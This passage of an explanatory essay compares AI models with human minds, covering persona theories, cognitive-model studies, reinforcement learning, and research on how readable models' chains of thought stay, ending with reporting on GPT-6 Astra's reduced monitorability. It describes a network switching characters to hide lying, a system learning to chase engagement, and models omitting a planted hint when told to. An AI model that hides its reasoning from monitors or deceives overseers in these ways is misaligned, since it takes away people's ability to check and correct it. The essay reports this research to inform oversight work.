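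On the rival view, the network is an agent with its own aims, and it plays the Assistant only because that serves them. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. Knowing the Assistant's character would then be of limited use, since the network could stop playing it. At the other extreme is the view that the network has no aims, like an operating system or a simulation engine, and every goal belongs to some character. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

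This switching would make some kinds of dishonesty hard to find. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, a search for a lying character would find nothing, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

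One way to tell these views apart is to look at what a model does when it isn't supposed to be the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without conversation formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with several lines of technical settings. This looks like plain text prediction, with no sign of an agent taking the opportunity to act outside the Assistant role.

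A test with an imaginary coin showed that later training had given the network a preference that affects its output even when the Assistant isn't speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in the user's voice, which said that heads would lead to a harmless probability question and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the pleasanter task held across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. This rules out the idea that the trained model is still a neutral predictor, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from. The network itself may have acquired preferences, as a believer in the shoggoth could argue, or the Assistant's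 traits may have spread into everything the network writes, which would fit the operating system view.

Stronger evidence for an alien agent would be a goal that shows up under many different characters, suits none of them, and has no obvious source in the training text. Researchers could also check whether later training creates new features inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the model after its later training, which favours reuse of human characters over a new agent built from scratch. They add that reused features may be easier to interpret, which could bias such counts in favour of their theory.

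The persona account also has a weakness, because it can be made to fit almost any strange behaviour. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and have answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 before correcting themselves. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a network that is trying to portray a sensible character and doing it badly. They may well be right, but an agent with alien habits would also behave in ways that look like a bad portrayal. The insecure code is better evidence for the persona account, because there the account correctly implies which change of wording should matter.

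Even if this account of today's assistants is right, their character may not be very stable. According to research on the Assistant direction listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, later training steers models towards one region of the space of personas "but only loosely tethers them to it". Emotional conversations can pull them away from that region. Pachocki also worries that a good persona may not survive hard optimisation.

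### Predicting what people choose

If pretraining gives a model so much information about people, a little extra training on human decisions should make it very good at predicting those decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They then took Meta's Llama 3.1 model, left its 70 billion weights unchanged, and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained the new weights to predict only the words that recorded a participant's choice, and called the resulting model Centaur.

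The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, using the same −log p penalty as in pretraining. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for plain Llama. Centaur did better than both, but by a modest margin. Plain Llama's result may be more striking, because it had only learned to predict and answer text, yet it did nearly as well as the specialised models.

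Centaur kept its advantage when the tasks changed. It had trained on an experiment in which participants choose between spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure. On a version with magic carpets, which was not in its training data, its predictions received a penalty of 0.51, where lower is better, against 0.61 for a specialised model. It had trained on games with two slot machines and with more than three, but not with exactly three. In the three-machine game it scored 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model. Centaur also predicted better than plain Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had excluded from its training, but its predictions there were still poor, with a penalty of 1.65.

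Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's ability to predict choices was specific to people. In a study of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35% accuracy, although the two sets of responses had matching statistics. Human participants had also predicted people's responses more accurately than the agent's.

The critics mostly accept these results but deny that they show Centaur thinks like a human. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested the model's short-term memory. According to a news story quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to, faster than a signal can travel from a person's eye to their hand. Bowers compares the model to a digital clock, which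 shows the same time as an analogue clock but has a quite different mechanism.

The memory result is damaging because the human limit comes from how the brain works. People forget the eighth digit whether they want to or not. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has access to every digit in its input, so it has no such limit unless training teaches it to imitate one. Centaur had learned to reproduce the effects of human limits in the experiments it trained on, but it did not show those limits outside them.

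Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains a person's, just because the two outputs are the same. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task to consult, but no training on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Models without Centaur's training also matched human brain scans well, which weakens another of the original claims, that training on behaviour had made Centaur's internal activity more like people's. Good predictions are therefore too easy to achieve to settle whether the models work like people, though these results don't show that they work differently.

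*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator of human behaviour could be useful without modelling how people think, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold, though he doesn't think Centaur is reliable enough yet. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents nevertheless ran experiments on Centaur in place of people, with 25 synthetic participants in each, and produced theories that could generalise to real human experiments.

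### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Behaviour can't settle how a model works, so researchers have to look inside it. The best evidence of a human-like arrangement inside a model comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which was inspired by the global workspace theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that run in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the other systems can read it. We can talk about and reason with only what is in the workspace.

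Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model can put into words. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called a vector. The model's next word is computed from the vector at the last layer, h_final. The researchers calculated how a small change in the vector at an earlier layer, h_ℓ, affects h_final at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged this derivative, ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, over a thousand prompts. Averaging mostly removes patterns that happen to affect the output in one odd context and keeps those that have a consistent effect, such as a pattern that tends to make the model say "spider" sooner or later in all kinds of contexts. The researchers call the set of these remaining patterns the J-space.

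About 25 of them are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but their influence is disproportionately large. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of that item into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Before the model answered, they replaced one part or the other with the matching part of a different item's representation. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part.

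The J-space also takes part in reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space before Claude answers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, so several processes must have been using the same representation. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout, Claude still wrote fluent sentences and found facts in a passage, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

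Nobody designed this division between flexible reasoning and automatic skill, and it looks a lot like ours. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, but they also list differences. The brain sustains a thought by cycling signals through loops, while information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction for each token. People can hold three or four items in mind, compared with 25 words for Claude, although further analysis suggested that those words form only about six coherent ideas. In people, a thought enters awareness all at once, and the evidence that something similar happens in Claude is still incomplete. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its past.

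Anthropic infers that a workspace is a general solution that intelligent systems reach, rather than a peculiarity of human brains. But the two cases are not independent. Claude learned from text by people who have such a workspace, report its contents and write out their reasoning in steps, so it may have picked up the arrangement from them. Anthropic's method also looks for patterns tied to single words in the model's vocabulary, so whatever it found would have a human name, and it leaves at least 90% of the activity undescribed.

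### What Claude did with 36 + 59

One calculation shows how much a model's undescribed processing can differ from its own account of itself. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92, while the other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

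The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. People learn this method at school and write it down when they explain a sum. The model had learned separately how to get the answer and how people explain getting it, and nothing in its training had required the two to match.

Dehaene and Naccache agree that the model's report had little to do with its method, but point out that people do this too. In experiments on choice blindness, people explain choices that they never made. Human introspection works fairly well for slow, step-by-step thinking and badly for anything fast, such as recognising a face. So the mismatch isn't a reason to call the model alien, though it does mean that one can't learn how a model thinks by asking it. The method itself is foreign, since hardly anybody adds two-digit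 numbers by estimating the sum roughly while working out the last digit exactly.

### When better models fit people worse

In at least two areas of research, the best models do not match people most closely, which suggests that training on human data does not steadily make models more human.

People slow down at words they didn't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word. Oh and Schuler (2023) tested five sizes of the GPT-Neo model and eight of the OPT model on two collections of reading times, and found that the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal values predicted reading times. The bigger models underestimated how long readers would spend on names, because they had been trained on so much text that they could predict obscure names that slow people down.

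The same two researchers then found that a model's fit to reading times typically peaks after about two billion tokens of training and gets worse from there. Llama 3, by comparison, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 7,500 times as many. In a later paper with Yue, they traced much of the problem to rare words, which large models trained on a lot of text predict too well. All these models are old and small by the standards of 2026, but the explanation should apply even more strongly to newer models, which were trained on more text.

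*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) qualifies the earlier findings, which were based on predictions from the models' last layer. When Kuribayashi and colleagues took predictions from the middle layers instead, the larger models fitted human reading at least as well as the smaller ones. It seems that a large model first forms expectations something like a human reader's, then improves on them in later layers. If so, researchers who looked only at the output would have missed a real likeness, which is the opposite of the mistake Centaur's critics warn about.

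The other area is vision. For some years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures, and many neuroscientists hoped that engineers would end up building a model of the visual system for them. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre report that progress has levelled off on three benchmarks of similarity to primate vision, and that in some cases the most accurate networks do worse than less accurate ones. They suspect that these networks have learned visual strategies that primates don't use.

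An earlier study from Linsley's group gives some support to this. It found that accurate networks relied on different parts of a picture from the ones that monkeys' neurons responded to, and that the gap grew with accuracy. When the researchers added training that pushed networks to use the features people use, this trade-off between accuracy and similarity went away. So an accurate network doesn't have to see differently from people, but it drifts that way without such training.

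In both areas, models became more like people as their ability grew, then less like them as it grew further. This makes sense if models improve at first mainly by learning regularities that people also use, and later have to learn ones that people miss. The pattern is tentative, and the two fields used very different models and measures.

### Models that resemble one another

There were signs that models were becoming more similar to one another, even as some became less like people. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances. They suggested that as networks get larger and more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the world, even if one network was trained on pictures and another on text.

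To test whether a vision model and a language model organise things in the same way, researchers give pictures to the first and their captions to the second. For each picture, they list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They then list the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and count how many pairs appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, the lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 1% on average (10 in 1,023). The best agreement that Huh and colleagues found was about 16%, which is well above chance but still far from a common picture of reality.

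*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in some of these comparisons. Some measures compare the whole layout of the representations, including all the distances between them. If each representation consists of d numbers and there are n examples, such a measure gives a score of roughly d/n even to unrelated models. Larger models use more numbers per representation, so their scores rise even if they are no more alike. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

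To correct the score, they shuffle the captions so that the pictures and captions no longer match, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times to learn what chance alone produces. The threshold τ is the value that 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. For a real score s, which can be at most 1, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model.

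The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. So more capable models agree more about which things are most alike, but there is little evidence that they agree on how far apart things are or on the overall layout. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

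*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares both neighbours and a skeleton of links that runs through the whole collection. Larger vision models generally showed stronger agreement on both, as long as the comparison allowed fairly loose matches in how similar the linked items were, but requiring closer matches weakened the agreement. This leaves a bit more room for shared global structure than Gröger and colleagues found, though the shared structure is still rough.

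Models can become more alike without becoming more like people. Two networks can resemble each other because they have similar architectures, similar training methods and much of the same data, or because some ways of representing the world are efficient. Human brains developed under different pressures. They have to control a body while using only about 20 watts themselves, and they forget most of what they read. Large language models are all free of these limits, which makes them more like one another. If two models have both memorised the name of a minor footballer, they will predict the same name in a sentence about him, and both will fail to predict how a reader who has never heard of him would respond. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could even converge on a distinction for which people have no concept.

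The agreement that does exist between models may also come partly from people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. If a vision model and a language model group the same pictures together, the grouping may reflect the structure of the world or the interests of the people who described it. Comparing models with each other can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ghosts

In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built the ability in. A language model instead gets its initial abilities by imitating people, which makes it a mimic without a body.

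Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute that gives a network some built-in ability. Patel objected that evolution doesn't hand down knowledge. The genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it must mainly pass on a way of learning. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle and separated two effects of pretraining that are easy to confuse. It fills the network with facts, and it builds circuits for picking up patterns and solving problems. He thinks the facts may be holding models back, because they rely on what they remember when they should be working something out. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

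That would remove much of what makes the ghosts human. It might also make them better at coping with situations nobody has written about, which people are good at.

Karpathy sees likenesses between models and brains, which surprise him because nobody was trying to build a brain. He compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. Patel put rough numbers on the difference. A version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token it trained on, but about 320 kilobytes for each token of the text it is currently processing, some 35 million times as much. People also remember the page in front of them better than last year's reading, but they can't access every word of a long document at will, as a transformer can.

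In a blog post from the same month, quoted in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, Karpathy suggests that ghosts, his term for language models, may be to animals as planes are to birds. Engineers built planes that fly without feathers. But a language model is trained on human text, while planes were never trained on recordings of birds. The model therefore starts with far more of its predecessor in it than any plane did, which is why it can pass for a person in conversation. How much of that it keeps depends on its later training. Karpathy told Patel that ghosts could become more animal-like over time, and that he would like them to. He also described imitation as a way to make reinforcement learning possible, and reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to keep imitating people.

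## How training for results moves an AI away from human methods

Pretraining rewards a model for writing what a person would have written, while reinforcement learning can reward it for getting the right answer by any method. How far this moves a model from human methods depends on how much better unusual methods score and how strongly the training keeps the model close to its pretrained behavior.

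### How a reward changes the odds

Call the pretrained model π₀ and the model after reinforcement learning π. Each gives every possible answer y a probability. Developers commonly look for the π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E[r(y)] is the average reward over the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the old ones, π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this movement.

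The best possible π has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, we can call this distribution π* and rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other π can do better. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and then divides by Z.

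Suppose a model initially uses a human-style method 99% of the time and an unusual method 1% of the time. The human-style method earns no reward, and the unusual one earns a reward of 1. β sets the penalty for moving away from the model's initial behavior. If β is 1, the unusual method's probability is multiplied by e (about 2.7), which leaves it at about 2.7% after rescaling. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), and the probability rises to more than 99.5%.

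The difference in reward matters just as much. If the human-style method had earned 0.9 instead of 0, the unusual method would rise only to 2.7%, even with β at 0.1. So this kind of training pushes a model strongly away from human methods where they fail, but barely at all where they work nearly as well as the alternatives.

Under the formula, a method's final probability also depends on its probability in the pretrained model. With β at 0.1, a method that the pretrained model would use one time in a million reaches only about 2.2%, and a method that starts at zero stays at zero. Real training is even more limited, because it can only reward attempts that the model makes. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved at least as many problems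 when given hundreds of attempts, which suggests that training had mostly taught the models to choose well among solutions they could already find.

Those models were small by the standards of 2026. Longer training might build a strange method out of steps that were each only slightly unusual when the model first tried them. Some developers have also dropped the penalty, as ByteDance and Tsinghua did in DAPO, a training recipe they published in 2025. Without it, only the length of the training and the range of what the model happens to try keep it near its human starting point.

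### Go with and without human games

The best-documented case of an AI moving away from human methods comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned in two stages, rather like a current language model. It first learned to predict human players' moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked to commentators like a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program estimated that a human would play that move about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. It didn't use the formula above, but it also started from human habits and could depart from them when another move looked more likely to win.

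AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned Go without any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and let it play itself for three days, beginning with random moves. It then won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. David Silver and his colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games to see what the human data contributed. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first day of training.

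AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from the one people are taught. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. But it also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later favored some variations that nobody had known. Quite different learners can evidently reach some of the same solutions when they work on the same problem. People can sometimes learn unfamiliar ways of playing, too. Researchers have taught grandmasters some of the chess ideas of AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero.

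Go suits this kind of learning very well. Its rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and every game has a winner, whereas very little office work has these features.

### The argument that experience will outgrow human data

Silver and Rich Sutton think the same thing will happen well beyond games. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data is reaching its limits. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality text that can still improve a strong model. And the most valuable discoveries, such as new theorems and technologies, are by definition missing from anything people have written.

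Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to learn mainly from the results of their actions. Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, and it would act in the world directly as well as through text. Its rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the strength of a material. Silver and Sutton contrast this with rewards based on a person's opinion of an untried plan, because an agent trained on opinions can't discover a plan that is better than its judges realise.

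They say human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that an agent that learns from experience could find more efficient ones. They also warn that an AI trained to imitate people copies their mistakes. A model trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one to the other, people had to make predictions, test them against the world, and find that they were wrong.

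One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a computer checking each one. To pass, a proof has to be valid, but it doesn't have to be one that a mathematician would think of or enjoy reading.

AlphaProof supports the argument, but proofs are nearly as easy to score as games of Go, and the argument is weakest for tasks that are hard to score. Pachocki reports that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Where no computer can check the result, developers still rely on human preferences, or on another AI that grades answers against a written set of principles. These rewards come from people's judgements, so they push a model towards answers people would approve of. Reinforcement learning can therefore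 push a model in different directions on different tasks, and the same model might reason quite strangely about algebra but rather conventionally about a difficult email.

Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and ways of thinking could make systems harder to interpret. How much harder depends a good deal on whether the models keep writing down their reasoning.

### Why a chain of thought starts out readable

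A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next one, which limits how many steps it can take in a row inside the network. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A model asked for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21 might write that 5 and 5 multiply to 25, notice that this is wrong, and then try 3 and 7. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, considers this lucky for safety researchers, because the limits of the architecture force models to put difficult reasoning into text.

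But this explains only why models write something down, not why they write it in English instead of a code of their own. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an explanation from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, so it learns to use words with roughly the meanings that people give them. When reinforcement learning begins, the model's notes are already in English.

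Training for results can leave chains of thought readable. Suppose two chains reach the same correct answer, one in plain English and the other in a private shorthand. If the reward depends only on the answer, training multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so English stays more likely than the shorthand by the same ratio as after pretraining. OpenAI's policy of not grading the reasoning itself relies on a similar idea. Pachocki explains that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in a chain of thought that nobody supervises. He adds that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from such supervision in the long run.

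This protection fails as soon as the wording affects the score. Suppose a developer, to save money, deducts 0.001 from the reward for every token of reasoning, and the shorthand is 500 tokens shorter than the English. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of shorthand relative to English by e⁵, or about 148. The developer didn't ask for unreadable reasoning, but the penalty rewards brevity, and articles, explanations and second thoughts are the easiest things to cut.

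The wording can affect the score in less obvious ways too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including developers accidentally letting the system that grades answers see the reasoning. Even when the grader sees only the answers, the same network writes both, so training it to give a certain kind of answer can change how it reasons. The paper itself finds that rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted can also make reasoning less informative. In practice, according to Pachocki, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the private reasoning separate from what they supervise.

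A model's reasoning can also become odd for no clear reason. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and its reasoning mixed languages. When the company rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained ordinary words, such as "vantage" and "disclaim", used in senses that researchers struggled to interpret. These habits might be useful abbreviations, or they might be random drift that persists because rewarding correct answers does not discourage strange words that cause no harm.

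Short reasoning is weaker evidence than it may seem that an AI has moved away from human methods. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to go back over, like a well-prepared student who needs less scrap paper in an exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, but Raschka doubts that anyone finds Sol much harder to interpret because its reasoning is shorter.

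### Reasoning without words

Some designs let a model do more reasoning without writing it out. They are attractive because a vector inside the network can hold far more information than a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The vector the network uses to choose that token might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. The network doesn't use all that capacity for distinct ideas, but when it chooses a token it still discards nearly everything it had computed at that point.

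In continuous latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps without putting them into words. COCONUT, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, feeds the model's final vector straight back in as the next input for several steps before the model returns to ordinary text. The researchers found that one such vector could keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas a sentence would have to commit to one. Their small model did better with this method than with written reasoning on a logic puzzle that needed planning, but worse on school mathematics.

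Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure how much reasoning a design allows between readable points. It counts the longest chain of elementary steps that a computation can take without passing through text. For an ordinary transformer this is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

where d is the number of values in each vector, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 values per vector and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. It can write a million words of reasoning without increasing that figure much, because each written token is a readable point where the count starts again. If the same model took 1,000 latent steps in a row instead, its depth would be 8.6 million. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

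The vectors may also lose any human meaning they started with. Training can't adjust a written word slightly, since the model writes either that word or another one. But it can adjust a vector by tiny amounts in thousands of directions at once, towards whatever is most useful to the next step. Redwood Research worries that these changes may not correspond to anything people would understand. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the model would then be thinking in a medium shaped by experience rather than by human language.

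### Looped transformers

A looped transformer changes the design less. It sends the same token through some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give its effective depth as

L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers that the model uses once, L_loop is the number that it repeats, and T is the number of repeats. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B repeats all its 48 layers four times, which makes 192. A research model described by Raschka has four layers that it uses once and four that it repeats. With 32 loops it has an effective depth of 132, though it stores only eight distinct layers.

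Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share their weights, but each pass still takes computing time. It also seems to help some tasks more than others. In the research model, scores on a test of everyday common sense stopped improving after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. Another study that Raschka describes found that looping improved multi-step reasoning but left the number of stored facts almost unchanged. Such a design would suit the "cognitive core" Karpathy wants, which would have less knowledge but the same problem-solving ability.

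A looped model can still write a chain of thought. It does more computation before each word, as a conventional model with more layers would. When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with conventional ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped models' reasoning was systematically less informative. They also ran the Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks, to test whether the written reasoning would mention relying on information added to the questions. In five tasks, they added the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three they added a condition that the model should take into account. When the prompt told the models not to mention the guess, more loops made them less likely to mention it on three of the five tasks. On logic questions, the smaller model's score fell from 78% with four loops to 42% with eight. There was no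 similar decline on the other two tasks with a guess or on the three with a condition. The Ouro models are much smaller than leading commercial systems, and their makers had set them to run with four loops, so the results are only a rough guide to what a large model trained to use more loops would do.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The argument about looping became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, reported that Astra used looping, also called recurrent depth. It said the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking.

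Other outlets repeated the claim, sometimes in stronger terms. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, writes that a looped model puts only its final answer into natural language. That can't be right for Astra, which still reasons in text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* also treats the looping as fact, but describes its effect more carefully. According to that article, Astra can often answer easier problems directly, and on harder ones it writes a shorter chain of thought than earlier models did.

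OpenAI has said less about the design. Raschka quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that didn't depend on architecture changes. Raschka thinks Astra probably does use loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement about depth would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes closer to a confirmation. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of layers.

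If the statement is accurate, Astra is far from a system that thinks for thousands of steps in private. With twice GPT-4's depth, it would take about as many consecutive steps before each word as GPT-4 took to produce two words. Redwood Research still considers even a doubling significant, because conventional models would need years of growth to become that much deeper.

OpenAI has been more open about the results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model's reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

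### Forty minutes without paper

The UK AI Security Institute tracks how much models can do without writing out their working. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the institute's tests, models must solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems estimated to take those students about six minutes.

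In September, the institute gave a preliminary figure of 30 minutes but warned that it might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides a partial check with a wider set of tasks. Its researchers told Astra to give the final answer as the first token of its reply, then estimated how long humans take to do tasks that Astra would get right half the time.

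The tests were too easy to measure the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tests gave 150 minutes, which the researchers didn't believe. They added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail every one, and got about 19 minutes. They judge that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The exact number deserves little trust because it depends so much on the imaginary tests. But Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on many of the real ones, including competition mathematics (77% against 39%) and a set of abstract visual puzzles (92% against 28%).

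People do most of their thinking without writing it down, and an experienced mathematician sees at a glance what a student needs a page to work out, so solving problems silently is not in itself inhuman. Astra's pattern of strengths is much less familiar. Without written working, it followed chains of ten lookups perfectly and solved most of the competition problems, yet it solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, small number grids that people fill in by arithmetic and elimination. The same method produced a figure of at least 15 minutes for competition mathematics and about half a minute for KenKen. A person who could solve the competition problems in their head would not normally do so badly at the puzzles.

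The researchers also appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem. Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, though the numbers contained no information about the problem. A transformer does some computation at every token it reads, so the extra tokens let Astra do more computation before answering. A person reading the numbers could not tell what that computation was.

### Where the silent reasoning comes from

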